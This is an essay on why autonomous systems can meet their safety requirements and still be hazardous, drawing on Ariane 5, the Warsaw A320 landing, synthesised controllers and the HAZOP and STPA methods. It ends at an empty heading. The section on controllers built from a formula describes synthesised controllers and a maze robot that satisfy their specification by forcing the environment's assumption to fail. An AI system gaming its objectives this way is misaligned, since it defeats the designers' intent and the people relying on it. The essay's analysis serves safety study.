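# Why an autonomous system can meet its safety requirements and still be hazardous

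## What safety requirements cover and what they leave open

A safety requirement states what must be true for the risk from a system to be acceptable. Engineers write them for aircraft, medical devices and chemical plants, and now for autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions with little or no human control. Every requirement covers some range of conditions, even if nobody has stated the range. A system can therefore meet all of its requirements and still be dangerous in a condition that nobody wrote down. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a simple, well-documented case. The software involved had worked well for years on another rocket.

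### The loss of Ariane 5

On its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, the European launcher Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the loss to the conversion of a single number.

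The conversion was part of a routine that aligns the inertial platform before launch and has no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, after a late hold in the countdown, the launch team could restart without repeating the alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. Teams used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and could not use the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". One of the routine's results, the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the value stayed well below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

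The equipment then did what its specification required and shut down the processor, as it would on any software exception. The back-up inertial unit stopped first. The active unit, with identical software, stopped about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. Lions points out that both units were still healthy when they switched themselves off. The active unit put diagnostic data on the line, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic load.

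Engineers had identified seven variables in this part of the code that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload under a target of 80%, and partly because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The supplier followed that specification, so nobody tested the unit against the trajectory, although a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

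Years of Ariane 4 flights were decent evidence that the unit could navigate, but no evidence about velocities that Ariane 4 never reached. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes a little too far when she argues in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, a 2004 study of the Ariane 5 accident and four others, that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. She also grants that the project had a sound reason for leaving working software alone, because changes often introduce errors.

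### The terms, applied to one driverless car

A *hazard* is a state of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. Firesmith (2006), in *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems*, gives the example of a lift moving while its door is open, though each condition is harmless without the other. For a driverless taxi that works in a single city, one hazard is travelling towards a person who is too close for it to stop. The matching safety requirement might be that the taxi does not hit people who cross its path.

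That requirement concerns people and streets, which the taxi's software does not control. So engineers also write a *specification*, a statement of what the machine itself must do, from which the requirement is supposed to follow. Suppose the specification requires the taxi to brake fully within half a second when the perception software reports a person within 30 metres ahead. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the taxi covers 7.5 metres in that half second. If full braking then slows it by 7.5 metres per second every second, it travels another 15 metres before stopping (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 225 / 15). The total is 22.5 metres, so the taxi stops before reaching a person first reported 30 metres ahead.

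On ice the deceleration might be 1.5 metres per second squared, which gives a braking distance of 75 metres and a total stopping distance of 82.5 metres. The taxi hits the person even though the brakes come on exactly as specified. The step from specification to requirement depended on an *environment assumption*, something the engineers took to be true of the surroundings. In this case, they assumed that the road would grip the tyres.

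The taxi's makers will have written some of their assumptions into its *operational design domain*, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, users) in which they mean it to operate. They might restrict it to streets inside the ring road, at up to 54 km/h, with no snow or ice. Other assumptions are unwritten, for instance that a person in the road will be standing up. Even a well-written requirement has such limits. Under one of Firesmith's model requirements, a subway train must not move with a door open more than once in 10,000 trips on average "under normal operating conditions", which Firesmith says exclude maintenance and fire. A train that pulled away with its doors open during a fire would therefore not breach the requirement.

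The taxi's perception software is a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written instructions. The specification can require the software to report people within 30 metres, but no engineer has written down what a person looks like, so the patterns of pixels that trigger a report depend on the training data.

*Unintended behaviour* is something a system does that its requirements neither specify nor account for. For example, the taxi might brake hard whenever a van ahead has a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors. An *unintended capability* is something a system can do that its designers neither specified nor sought, whether or not it has done it yet. If the taxi's route-planning software learned from recordings of human drivers, the taxi may be able to force its way into a queue by edging forward until somebody gives way. Testers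 can find the needless braking in the taxi's logs once it has happened, but they may find no sign of the queue-jumping there until the taxi first meets a queue it can push into.

### Reliability, correctness and safety

Engineers and buyers often confuse reliability, correctness and safety. A reliable system keeps working, a correct one does what its specification demands, and a safe one does not cause unacceptable harm, though people disagree about how much harm is acceptable. Leveson's lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, define safety as freedom from accidents, and an accident as any unplanned event that causes a loss, including property damage and pollution. Under Firesmith's definition, engineers lower risk to a level that legitimate stakeholders can accept. This is easier to apply to a vehicle in traffic, because nobody could promise that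 no harm will ever occur there.

A taxi whose computer crashes every morning before it leaves the depot is unreliable but safe, while one that brakes on ice exactly as specified is reliable and correct but can still run someone over. Measures that improve one of these properties may do nothing for another. Ariane 5 carried two inertial units so that one could take over if the other broke. This protected against a worn part or a bad solder joint, but not against a design error that both units shared. Lions attributed the choice to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Functional safety standards for cars also focus on malfunctions, which do not include a taxi braking on ice as specified.

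### How correct software can be unsafe

The same slides by Leveson list three ways in which software can be highly reliable, correct and still unsafe. The specified behaviour may be unsafe once the software is part of a larger system. The requirements may omit a behaviour needed for safety. Or the software may do something unintended and unsafe beyond what the requirements specify.

In a 2019 talk, Leveson used the Boeing 787 battery fires as an example of unsafe specified behaviour. Various electronics shut down, including the ventilation, which left no way to send the smoke out of the cabin. By her account, the software had met all its requirements.

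Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, is her clearest example of a missing requirement. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded. The software requirements did not describe that signal, so the programmers did not account for it. In the most likely reconstruction, the software registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

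Behaviour beyond the specification is harder to find in spacecraft, because someone wrote every line of their code for a purpose. The alignment routine on Ariane 5 comes close, since it was running in flight although that rocket did not need it. The Ariane loss also had elements of the other two problems. The specification called for a shutdown on any exception, which proved unsafe, and the requirements left out the rocket's trajectory.

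When the requirements specify unsafe behaviour, it is written down, and a reviewer who understands the whole system can object to it. The difficulty with autonomous systems lies mostly in missing requirements and surplus behaviour, which engineers have to look for in different ways. A requirement is missing when nobody considered some fact about the world during design, so engineers look for it by thinking about roads, weather and people. They cannot find it by reading the code, because the relevant code was never written. Surplus behaviour is already in the system, so the search has to start there. In hand-written software, a reviewer can look for lines that do not trace back to any requirement, but a learned component has no such lines to check.

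Engineers fix a missing requirement by adding a response, and they deal with surplus behaviour by removing it or limiting what it can affect. Tests based on the requirements are poor at revealing either problem. Surplus behaviour may not even violate a requirement, because specifications rarely describe what software must not do, as Leveson observes. Standards and industry practice often forbid such negative requirements, although most safety constraints are easiest to express that way.

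### How often the requirements are at fault

Leveson, who has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, reports that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has looked at came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Jackson, Millett and Thomas, who edited a National Academies report on the same problem, wrote in a published reply to her that their report supports her arguments, but they added no count of their own.

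This claim rests on one expert's experience with accident cases. That experience deserves weight because few people have read so many accident reports, but the cases were not chosen by any stated rule, and the expert who holds the thesis also sorted the evidence. The claim's wording also makes it easy to support, because after almost any accident one can name a requirement that would have prevented it and conclude that the requirements were incomplete.

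HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, is a more modest source and in some ways a better one. Its analysis of control-system incidents dates from the first edition of 1995, and HSE left it unchanged. It covers 34 incidents and gives each a primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade summary, has the full breakdown:

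| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification was the largest single cause, though not the majority. The 44% figure represents only 15 incidents, and reclassifying three of them would move it by nine percentage points. HSE also wrote the booklet to raise awareness, using case studies of obvious and preventable defects, so the sample is poorly suited to estimating a rate. Still, about five incidents fall under design and implementation, which does not fit well with a count of none.

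Newer figures support the same conclusion as HSE's. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (2024), Lorraine Prokop of NASA reviewed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nearly all in aerospace. In 40% of them, the problem was missing code, caused by unanticipated situations and missing requirements. Ordinary programming errors accounted for 16%.

Ariane 5 is in that 16%. Prokop codes it as a programming error with no missing code, while Lions wrote of specification and design errors and Leveson emphasizes the missing trajectory. Sources also classify the 1991 Patriot failure differently. The missile battery failed to intercept a Scud, and 28 soldiers died. A rounding error in its software grew the longer the system ran. Prokop counts this as a programming error, while Firesmith lists it as a missing requirement about running time. Because both descriptions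 are accurate, percentages in this field are not very reliable, even to the nearest ten points.

Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, rather than through accidents, and compared the potentially hazardous ones with the rest. Leveson reports that the potentially hazardous errors arose most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

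Some of the missing requirements may have been unrealistic to expect. Prokop gives the example of the F-22 fighter, whose software failed in 2007 when the aircraft first crossed the international date line. She doubts that a requirement about the date line was realistic, and thinks a test that replicated the real flight would have been more likely to catch the problem. She judged 16% of her incidents, about nine, to be unknown unknowns, meaning conditions that the project could not have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort, though she calls that judgement highly subjective. But 22 incidents involved missing code, so even if all nine were among them, at least 13 came from situations that somebody could reasonably have anticipated.

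## Why meeting every requirement proves nothing about conditions outside the assumptions

Better foresight would have prevented some of those failures, but it would not change what a met requirement proves. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explain the logical reason in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, a January 1997 paper. (This Jackson is a British software engineer, not the editor of the National Academies report.) According to Zave, their framework can be used to determine exactly when requirements engineering has succeeded.

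### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

The framework rests on one relation:

K, S ⊢ R

K is domain knowledge, which consists of the environment assumptions. S is the machine's specification, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from K and S. For the taxi, R is that it does not hit people, S is the half-second braking rule, and K includes the claim that the tyres will grip.

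In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) describes R as a wish and K as a claim of fact (he writes E where the later literature writes K). R has to follow from K and S alone, so K must include everything the argument assumes about the world.

Suppose the deduction is valid and the machine does everything in S. R must then be true if K is true. The deduction is still valid if K is false, but it no longer guarantees R, so the taxi may hit the person or miss.

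Easterbrook's draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?* (2004) says engineers can check that a program satisfies its specification (S), and that S and the assumptions about the world (K) together ensure the requirements (R). If the documents are precise enough, a computer could in principle do both checks. But engineers have to judge whether K and R describe the world correctly, and two competent people may disagree. Even if a team tested its program against S for every possible input, it would not learn whether K is correct.

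K is also partly a forecast, because it has to describe the surroundings as they will be once the machine is running. Jackson calls traffic patterns and human habits notoriously hard to predict. If people learn that driverless taxis always stop, they may start to step out in front of them. An assumption about pedestrians that was true during design would then become false because the taxis stop so reliably.

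### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt carrying 70 people landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) is the official account.

The A320 could slow down in three ways after touchdown. Ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings, rose to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. Thrust reversers redirected the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels had brakes. Because reverse thrust in flight is especially dangerous, the aircraft's computers kept the spoilers and reversers locked until they detected signs of a landing. The spoilers would extend only if both main landing gear legs carried enough weight to compress their shock absorbers, at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels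 on both legs were turning at the equivalent of more than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both legs were compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers or the reversers.

Those conditions are S in the relation. R requires the devices to stay locked while the aircraft is in the air and to be available when it is on the runway. K, the claim that connects S to R, is roughly that an aircraft on the runway will very soon press down on both legs or spin up the wheels on both.

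Other aircraft had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew added 20 knots to their approach speed. The tailwind was about 25 knots on the approach and about 18 knots at touchdown, against a limit of 10. The crew had banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right landing gear leg touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, but they did not work. Four seconds after the first contact, the reverser levers were at full, also with no effect. The left leg came down nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres. The computers then released the spoilers and reversers, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

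The Main Commission found that the aircraft was serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers deployed once their conditions were true, so the specification S held throughout. For nine seconds, however, the domain assumption K was false, and the half of the requirement R that concerned the runway was not met.

Clive Leyman, an aeronautical engineer with earlier connections to Airbus, explained the long delay in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). He estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the 59-tonne aircraft. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both legs takes 12.6. Even a landing with level wings would have involved a delay of about four seconds. The wheel-speed condition might have helped, but the tyres were worn and lightly loaded, so they slid on the water and did not spin up. The same lack of weight therefore suppressed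 both of the signs of landing that the designers had provided.

Leyman also calculated that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots, leaving a margin of eight, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, leaving only three. The crew crossed the threshold 29 knots fast. K therefore included an assumption about what an airline's manual would allow, and the airline could change its manual without modifying the aircraft.

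The braking logic explains only part of the accident. The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes, since they landed with an excessive tailwind when they could still have gone around, and it treated the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. Leyman writes that the aircraft would have stopped at 2,510 metres if one main leg and the nose wheel had been enough to trigger braking, as on the later A330, but according to his table that figure also assumes that the tyres did not slide. With only the trigger changed, the distance is 2,745 metres, barely inside the runway. Keeping to Lufthansa's own speed and tailwind limits would have reduced it to 2,225 metres.

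The regulators changed S. France made the modification mandatory in August 1996 through GSAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998) gave US airlines 12 months to do the same, at an estimated $1,020 per aircraft. The spoilers now extend partially when only one main leg is compressed. This would have helped at Warsaw, where the right leg was compressed from the first contact. But the modified system still depends on an assumption, though a weaker one. If the threshold per leg stayed the same, a landing at 149 knots with level wings would put less than five tonnes on each leg, and the spoilers would again stay down.

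Easterbrook, who teaches a simplified version of the case, also concludes that engineers who correct one false assumption can never be sure the others will hold in every circumstance. His example is mice that stow away in the wheel compartments and exercise on the wheels, which would make a parked or flying aircraft appear to be rolling.

### Controllers built from a formula

Nobody at Airbus wanted the brakes to come on late in the rain. People who build machines have intentions that they leave out of the specification, and designing with those intentions in mind often makes a machine work in conditions the specification doesn't cover. In *reactive synthesis*, an engineer writes the specification as a logical formula, and a program constructs a controller that satisfies it however the surroundings behave. The controller is correct by construction and no person designs its details, so it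 shows what the specification requires when nobody adds any common sense.

The usual formula is "assumption → guarantee", where the arrow means "if the assumption is true, the guarantee is true". Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, set out the four possible outcomes:

| | Assumption broken | Assumption kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee broken** | Formula satisfied | Formula violated |
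| **Guarantee kept** | Formula satisfied | Formula satisfied |

Once the assumption is broken, the formula is satisfied whatever the controller does. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must serve every plane on time, assuming that fewer than 100 arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, the system could ignore it or serve all the planes a little late, but it could also stop serving planes altogether, and each of these responses would satisfy the formula equally well.

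Software has produced such controllers. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) presents one that shares a resource between two clients. It must grant each request at the next step and never grant two at once, on the assumption that the clients never make requests simultaneously. If they do so even once, the controller enters a state that it never leaves, and neither client gets another grant. This may happen because the requirements no longer constrain the controller once the assumption is broken, and a synthesis program that also tries to keep the circuit small can exploit that freedom.

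A controller can also make the assumption false. In another example from the 2014 paper, the controller must grant every request at the next step. The assumption is that requests keep coming for ever and that the client never repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the controller never grants anything, the client cannot keep making requests after the first one without breaking the rule against repeating them. The assumption therefore fails, and the formula is satisfied.

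Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, got a similar result from slugs, an existing synthesis tool. They placed two robots in a maze of six cells. The tool had to make the first robot visit two corners again and again, assuming that the second robot would keep visiting the other two. In the resulting strategy, the first robot waits for the second to move out of the way, drives into one of the second robot's corners and stays there. The second robot can never return to that corner, which breaks the assumption, so the first robot no longer has to visit its own corners. Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies.

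These problems are small and artificial, and a human designer would have rejected every one of the solutions, but each solution is provably correct. Any good behaviour outside the assumptions therefore has to come from something other than the formula, such as the designer's habits or luck. Training similarly leaves some of a learned component's behaviour undetermined, which researchers call underspecification.

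### What the repairs still assume

Researchers have tried to make synthesised controllers behave better when assumptions fail. *Error-resilient synthesis* ranks keeping the guarantee above breaking it, whether or not the assumption holds. In one version, the controller must keep its guarantees through each batch of up to k violations, for a fixed number k, provided it has enough time without violations to recover between batches. If a batch has more than k violations, or the time between batches is too short, nothing is guaranteed.

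*Robust synthesis* allows some failure but limits it. In the RATSY version, a finite number of errors by the surroundings may cause only a finite number of errors by the system. The repaired controller for two clients handles simultaneous requests by discarding one and granting the other, then carries on. In simulations, most systems recovered with one error or none. But the guarantee is only that the system's errors will eventually end, with no limit on their number or severity, and it doesn't hold if the surroundings never stop making errors. This is reasonable for a controller that shares a resource, but a single error by a taxi could be fatal. With 15 clients, adding robustness also increased the controller from 2,215 lines of code to 6.2 million, and the time to build it from 3.3 seconds to more than seven hours.

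*Cooperative synthesis* addresses the problem of controllers that push their surroundings into breaking the assumption. Majumdar and colleagues require a strategy that always leaves the other robot able to reach its goals. In the maze, each robot then made way for the other, as intended. The method depends on the other robot pursuing its goals whenever it can. In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer rank levels of cooperation and build a controller that reaches the highest one available. At the top level, the controller can ensure that both the assumption and the guarantee hold without help from its surroundings. At lower levels, it can only keep it possible for both to hold, and it needs its surroundings to cooperate.

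A controller can also hand over to a person when it predicts a problem. This works only if the person is ready, has enough warning and is able to act. The last condition was not met at Warsaw, where the crew could not deploy the spoilers or reversers.

The 2014 survey judged eleven approaches against four goals, and none met all of them: being correct, keeping guarantees as well as possible when assumptions fail, continuing to try when success is uncertain, and cooperating. The later work on cooperation addresses all four, but even if it succeeded completely, a gap would remain because all these methods work on signals. A controller can be robust against two simultaneous requests because it can register requests. But the formula doesn't include the assumption that the signal "request" means somebody has asked for the resource. At Warsaw, the signal meant to show that the aircraft was on the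 ground failed.

### How rare conditions can dominate the risk

How much a gap in the assumptions matters depends on how often the system operates outside them and on what happens there. The overall rate of harm per hour is a sum of two terms:

harm rate = P(inside) × P(harm given inside) + P(outside) × P(harm given outside)

The overall chance of harm per hour is P(inside) × P(harm | inside) + P(outside) × P(harm | outside), where P(inside) is the share of operating hours in which the assumptions hold and P(outside) is the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a system causes harm once in ten million hours (1e-7 per hour) when its assumptions hold. One hour in 10,000 falls outside them (1e-4), and the chance of harm in such an hour is one in ten (0.1). The inside term is then almost exactly 1e-7, and the outside term is 1e-4 × 0.1 = 1e-5, about a hundred times larger. Together they amount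 to harm about once in 99,000 hours. Making the system ten times safer inside its assumptions would lower that total chance of harm by less than 1%.

The outside term would be a negligible 1e-11 if an hour outside the assumptions were no more dangerous than an hour inside them. The argument from K, S and R shows only that meeting the requirements leaves P(harm given outside) unknown, and that probability may well be small. A taxi on an icy street hits nobody if the street is empty. At Warsaw, the commission calculated that the aircraft needed roughly 300 to 450 metres more to stop. On a runway as long as the airport's other one, 3,690 metres, it would probably have stopped in time despite the same nine-second delay.

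Tests within the assumed conditions often provide evidence, though not proof, about conditions outside them. A taxi that brakes well at 54 km/h will very likely brake well at 56. This evidence weakens as conditions move further from those tested, and it is no use where behaviour changes abruptly, as it did in Ariane 5's software when one number passed 32,767.

Someone who knows nothing about conditions outside the assumptions has to allow for a harmful event in every hour the system operates under those conditions. Keeping the outside term below 1e-7 would then require the system to operate outside its assumptions for less than one hour in ten million. A fleet of 1,000 taxis running day and night would take about 14 months to accumulate ten million hours. Estimating so small a share is a separate problem, discussed later.

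The split also depends on how the engineers define the operational design domain. Suppose the taxi company excludes dusk because its cars see badly then. The harm rate inside the domain falls, and the requirements become easier to meet. But if the cars still drive at dusk, people are in as much danger as before, and the harm has only moved from one term to the other. The system's own behavior can also change P(outside), as when the robot in the maze raised it by parking.

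### Requiring no harm at all

An obvious answer is to drop the conditions and require that the system cause no harm in any circumstances, so that nothing lies outside the requirement.

No useful system can satisfy the requirement if it is taken literally. If a person steps out ten metres in front of a taxi travelling at 54 km/h, the taxi needs 22.5 metres to stop on a dry road, so no software can stop it in time. A taxi can avoid the problem by staying in its depot, but then it carries no passengers, and an aircraft already in the air does not have that option. In the maze, if the other robot may park in the middle and stay there, no strategy gets the first robot to both its corners, and a synthesis tool given the guarantee without the assumption will report that no controller exists. Sometimes the system lacks the information it would need. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to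 cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the buttons and sensors cannot identify who pressed what or who has left.

The requirement could instead serve as a general aim, which is how many engineers would read it, but they would still need a specification to build from. According to Jackson, a specification has to come down to instructions of the form "whenever this condition is true, do that within a certain time", or "do not do it", where the condition depends only on signals that the machine has received. Harm is not a signal, so engineers need claims about people, roads and tyres to connect it to brake pressures and sensor readings, and those claims are K again. Testers cannot test "any circumstances" either. They have to choose some, and nobody could be sure that their list was complete if, as Jackson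 writes, any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

A softer version requires the controller to cause as little harm as possible. Unlike the plain formula, it still requires the controller to limit harm after an assumption has failed. But somebody has to define how much each outcome counts, and then either plan for the worst case or supply probabilities for how the surroundings will behave, which are also assumptions.

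In a case like Warsaw, the braking logic would have breached the broad requirement, even though it did everything its actual specification demanded. That difference might matter in court or in a contract, but the broad requirement would not have helped the engineers who designed the aircraft. Before the accident, they could not have shown that the logic met it, and they would still have had to think of a fast landing on one leg in standing water.

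## How hazard analysis searches for missing conditions and where it stops

Engineers try to find such conditions in advance through *hazard analysis*, in which a team works through a design, lists the ways it could contribute to harm, and writes requirements to prevent them. Some of the best-known methods come from missile projects and chemical plants. Autonomous systems are harder to analyse, largely because much of what they ought to do has never been written down.

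### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. Any complex project has such a gap, and reviews and field tests usually narrow it. The paper argues that the normal conditions for writing a complete specification are absent for autonomous systems.

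This is partly because a city street contains road users of many shapes and speeds, and new kinds of vehicle keep appearing. The system itself is also complicated. Its software has to combine the outputs of several types of sensor, each of which has weaknesses.

The gap also grows because the machine takes over judgements that people used to make. A driver who comes to a flooded underpass might check how far the water reaches up the kerb, or wait to see whether the van in front gets through. No car's specification ever mentioned these judgements. Once there is no driver, somebody has to specify what the car does, even when it has no completely safe option.

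With machine learning, engineers can supply examples of behaviour that they cannot describe, but Burton and colleagues argue that showing that the learned behaviour matches the intention is no easier than describing it. In their example, a classifier gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives the object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign.

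A company can narrow the gap by restricting where and when the car drives, for instance to a well-mapped district or to motorways in good weather. This makes the car less useful, and the specification still has to cover everything that can happen within those limits.

### Why the car industry needed two standards

For years the car industry's main standard for electronic safety was ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming fault. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) explains in the introduction to a second standard, ISO 21448, that engineers using the older one assume the intended function is safe and look for faults that make the car deviate from it. ISO 26262 covers a taxi that drives into a flood because its camera failed, while ISO 21448 covers one that does so with a working camera and no malfunction, because its software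 classed the flood as a wet road.

The newer standard concerns *functional insufficiencies*, which are gaps in the specification or limits on what the equipment can do. An insufficiency causes no trouble until a *triggering condition* activates it. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. The car might drive for years before it encounters that circumstance.

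ISO concedes that these insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers, but it treats them separately because they need different measures. This seems right, since a search for deviations from the intended function will not find much if the intention was incomplete. The terms can be confusing, though, because ISO defines "intended functionality" as the specified functionality, while Burton and colleagues reserve "intended" for what people want, whether or not they have specified it. They also complained in 2019 that the early version of the standard concentrated on driver assistance, but the 2022 edition covers every level of driving automation.

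ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers keep the evidence that the car copes | Engineers change the design or restrict its use, then test again |
| **Unknown** | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | Engineers search for these scenarios before and after release |

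Engineers first describe the function and its hazards and set a criterion for acceptable risk, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre. They then look for possible insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and respond by improving the system, restricting where it operates or handing control to a person. Next they test the known scenarios and search for unknown ones, often by simulation and long drives. If they judge the remaining risk acceptable, they recommend release and continue to monitor the cars in use.

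Each discovery moves a scenario from the unknown unsafe area to the known unsafe area, and a successful repair then moves it to the known safe area. The team can count the scenarios it has moved, but it can only estimate statistically how many unknown unsafe scenarios remain, and those estimates depend on assumptions.

### HAZOP guidewords on a flooded road

ISO 21448 requires engineers to look for triggering conditions, and one method they can use is the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP. The chemical industry developed it for fluids flowing through pipes. Analysts combine a property of the flow, such as pressure, with each word in a fixed list of guidewords like "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each resulting deviation, such as "more pressure", they consider what could cause it and what harm might follow.

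In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapted the method to cars, where the flow is information about the scene. They dropped the guidewords about sequence and added "intermittent", for an object that the software detects, loses and detects again. One of their examples for the guideword "other than" is a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light.

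Suppose the taxi from the earlier examples is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a dip in the road that has filled with water. The analysts choose the depth of water ahead as the property to examine. Their table might include these rows:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not | The software reports no water | The taxi enters at full speed and loses its grip |
| Less | It reports 40 cm of water as 5 cm | The taxi drives in and stalls |
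| As well as | It reports a flood where the road is only shiny | The taxi brakes hard and the car behind hits it |
| Late | It reports the water when the taxi is nearly there | The taxi is still moving when it reaches the water |
| Intermittent | The report comes and goes | The taxi brakes, speeds up and brakes again |

The "late" row leads to a numerical requirement. If the wet road allows a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the taxi travels 7.5 metres before the brakes are fully on and another 22.5 metres while braking, so the perception software must report standing water at least 30 metres ahead. The "less" row suggests a further requirement, that the taxi treat water as too deep to cross unless its sensors have measured the depth. The "as well as" row shows that the taxi must not be too cautious, because stopping for every shiny patch would also be hazardous.

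All of this depended on somebody putting "depth of water" in the table. Molloy and McDermid's worked example, a partial analysis of a lane-keeping system, includes a row for each way the software could misjudge the drivable area. It lists verges, hard shoulders, bus and cycle lanes and pavements as places the car might wrongly enter, but does not mention a flooded stretch of the road itself. The analysts could use the guidewords to find the right property, but they had to think of the particular conditions themselves.

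### STPA on the same road

Leveson's method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), starts from how a system is controlled. It treats accidents as the result of a failure to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even when every component works. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes STPA as a replacement for methods such as HAZOP in complex systems. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) sets out the steps of STPA, which might go as follows for the taxi.

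The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as death, injury and a blocked route for ambulances. They then link these losses to hazards, such as the taxi entering water it cannot cross or stopping where it obstructs traffic.

Next they draw the control structure. The company's operations centre opens and closes streets to the fleet. The driving software controls the brakes and steering and receives feedback from the sensors. The taxi reports to the operations centre.

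The analysts then take each command and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. The system might fail to give a command when it is needed, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. If the command to brake stopped too soon, for example, the taxi would slow down for the water, then release its brakes and drive in. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,791 taxis whose software could let this happen on faster roads.

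Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command. In one imaginary scenario, the perception software reports a wet surface, and the driving software has a rule to slow the taxi on wet surfaces. Once the taxi has slowed, the rule is satisfied, so the software releases the brakes. No part has failed. The analysts would add a requirement that, after slowing for standing water, the taxi must not enter it until the sensors have confirmed a safe depth.

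In another scenario, the city has issued a flood warning, but nobody has passed it to the people in the operations centre who close streets to the fleet. That leads to a requirement to close a street within some number of minutes after a warning. The HAZOP table above would not have produced this requirement, because flood warnings do not pass through the taxi's perception system. Molloy and McDermid likewise see merit in STPA for the whole vehicle but prefer guidewords for sensing, where information flows from one stage to the next. They also found STPA harder to apply when a driver and a machine share control.

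The new rule about entering water makes the other hazard more likely, because a taxi that stops for water may block the street. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several Waymo taxis caused traffic jams in a storm that November because they could not get through flooded streets. An STPA team would consider this hazard from the start if it had listed blocked roads among the losses, but could easily miss it if it had listed only injuries to passengers.

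### Starting from the surroundings

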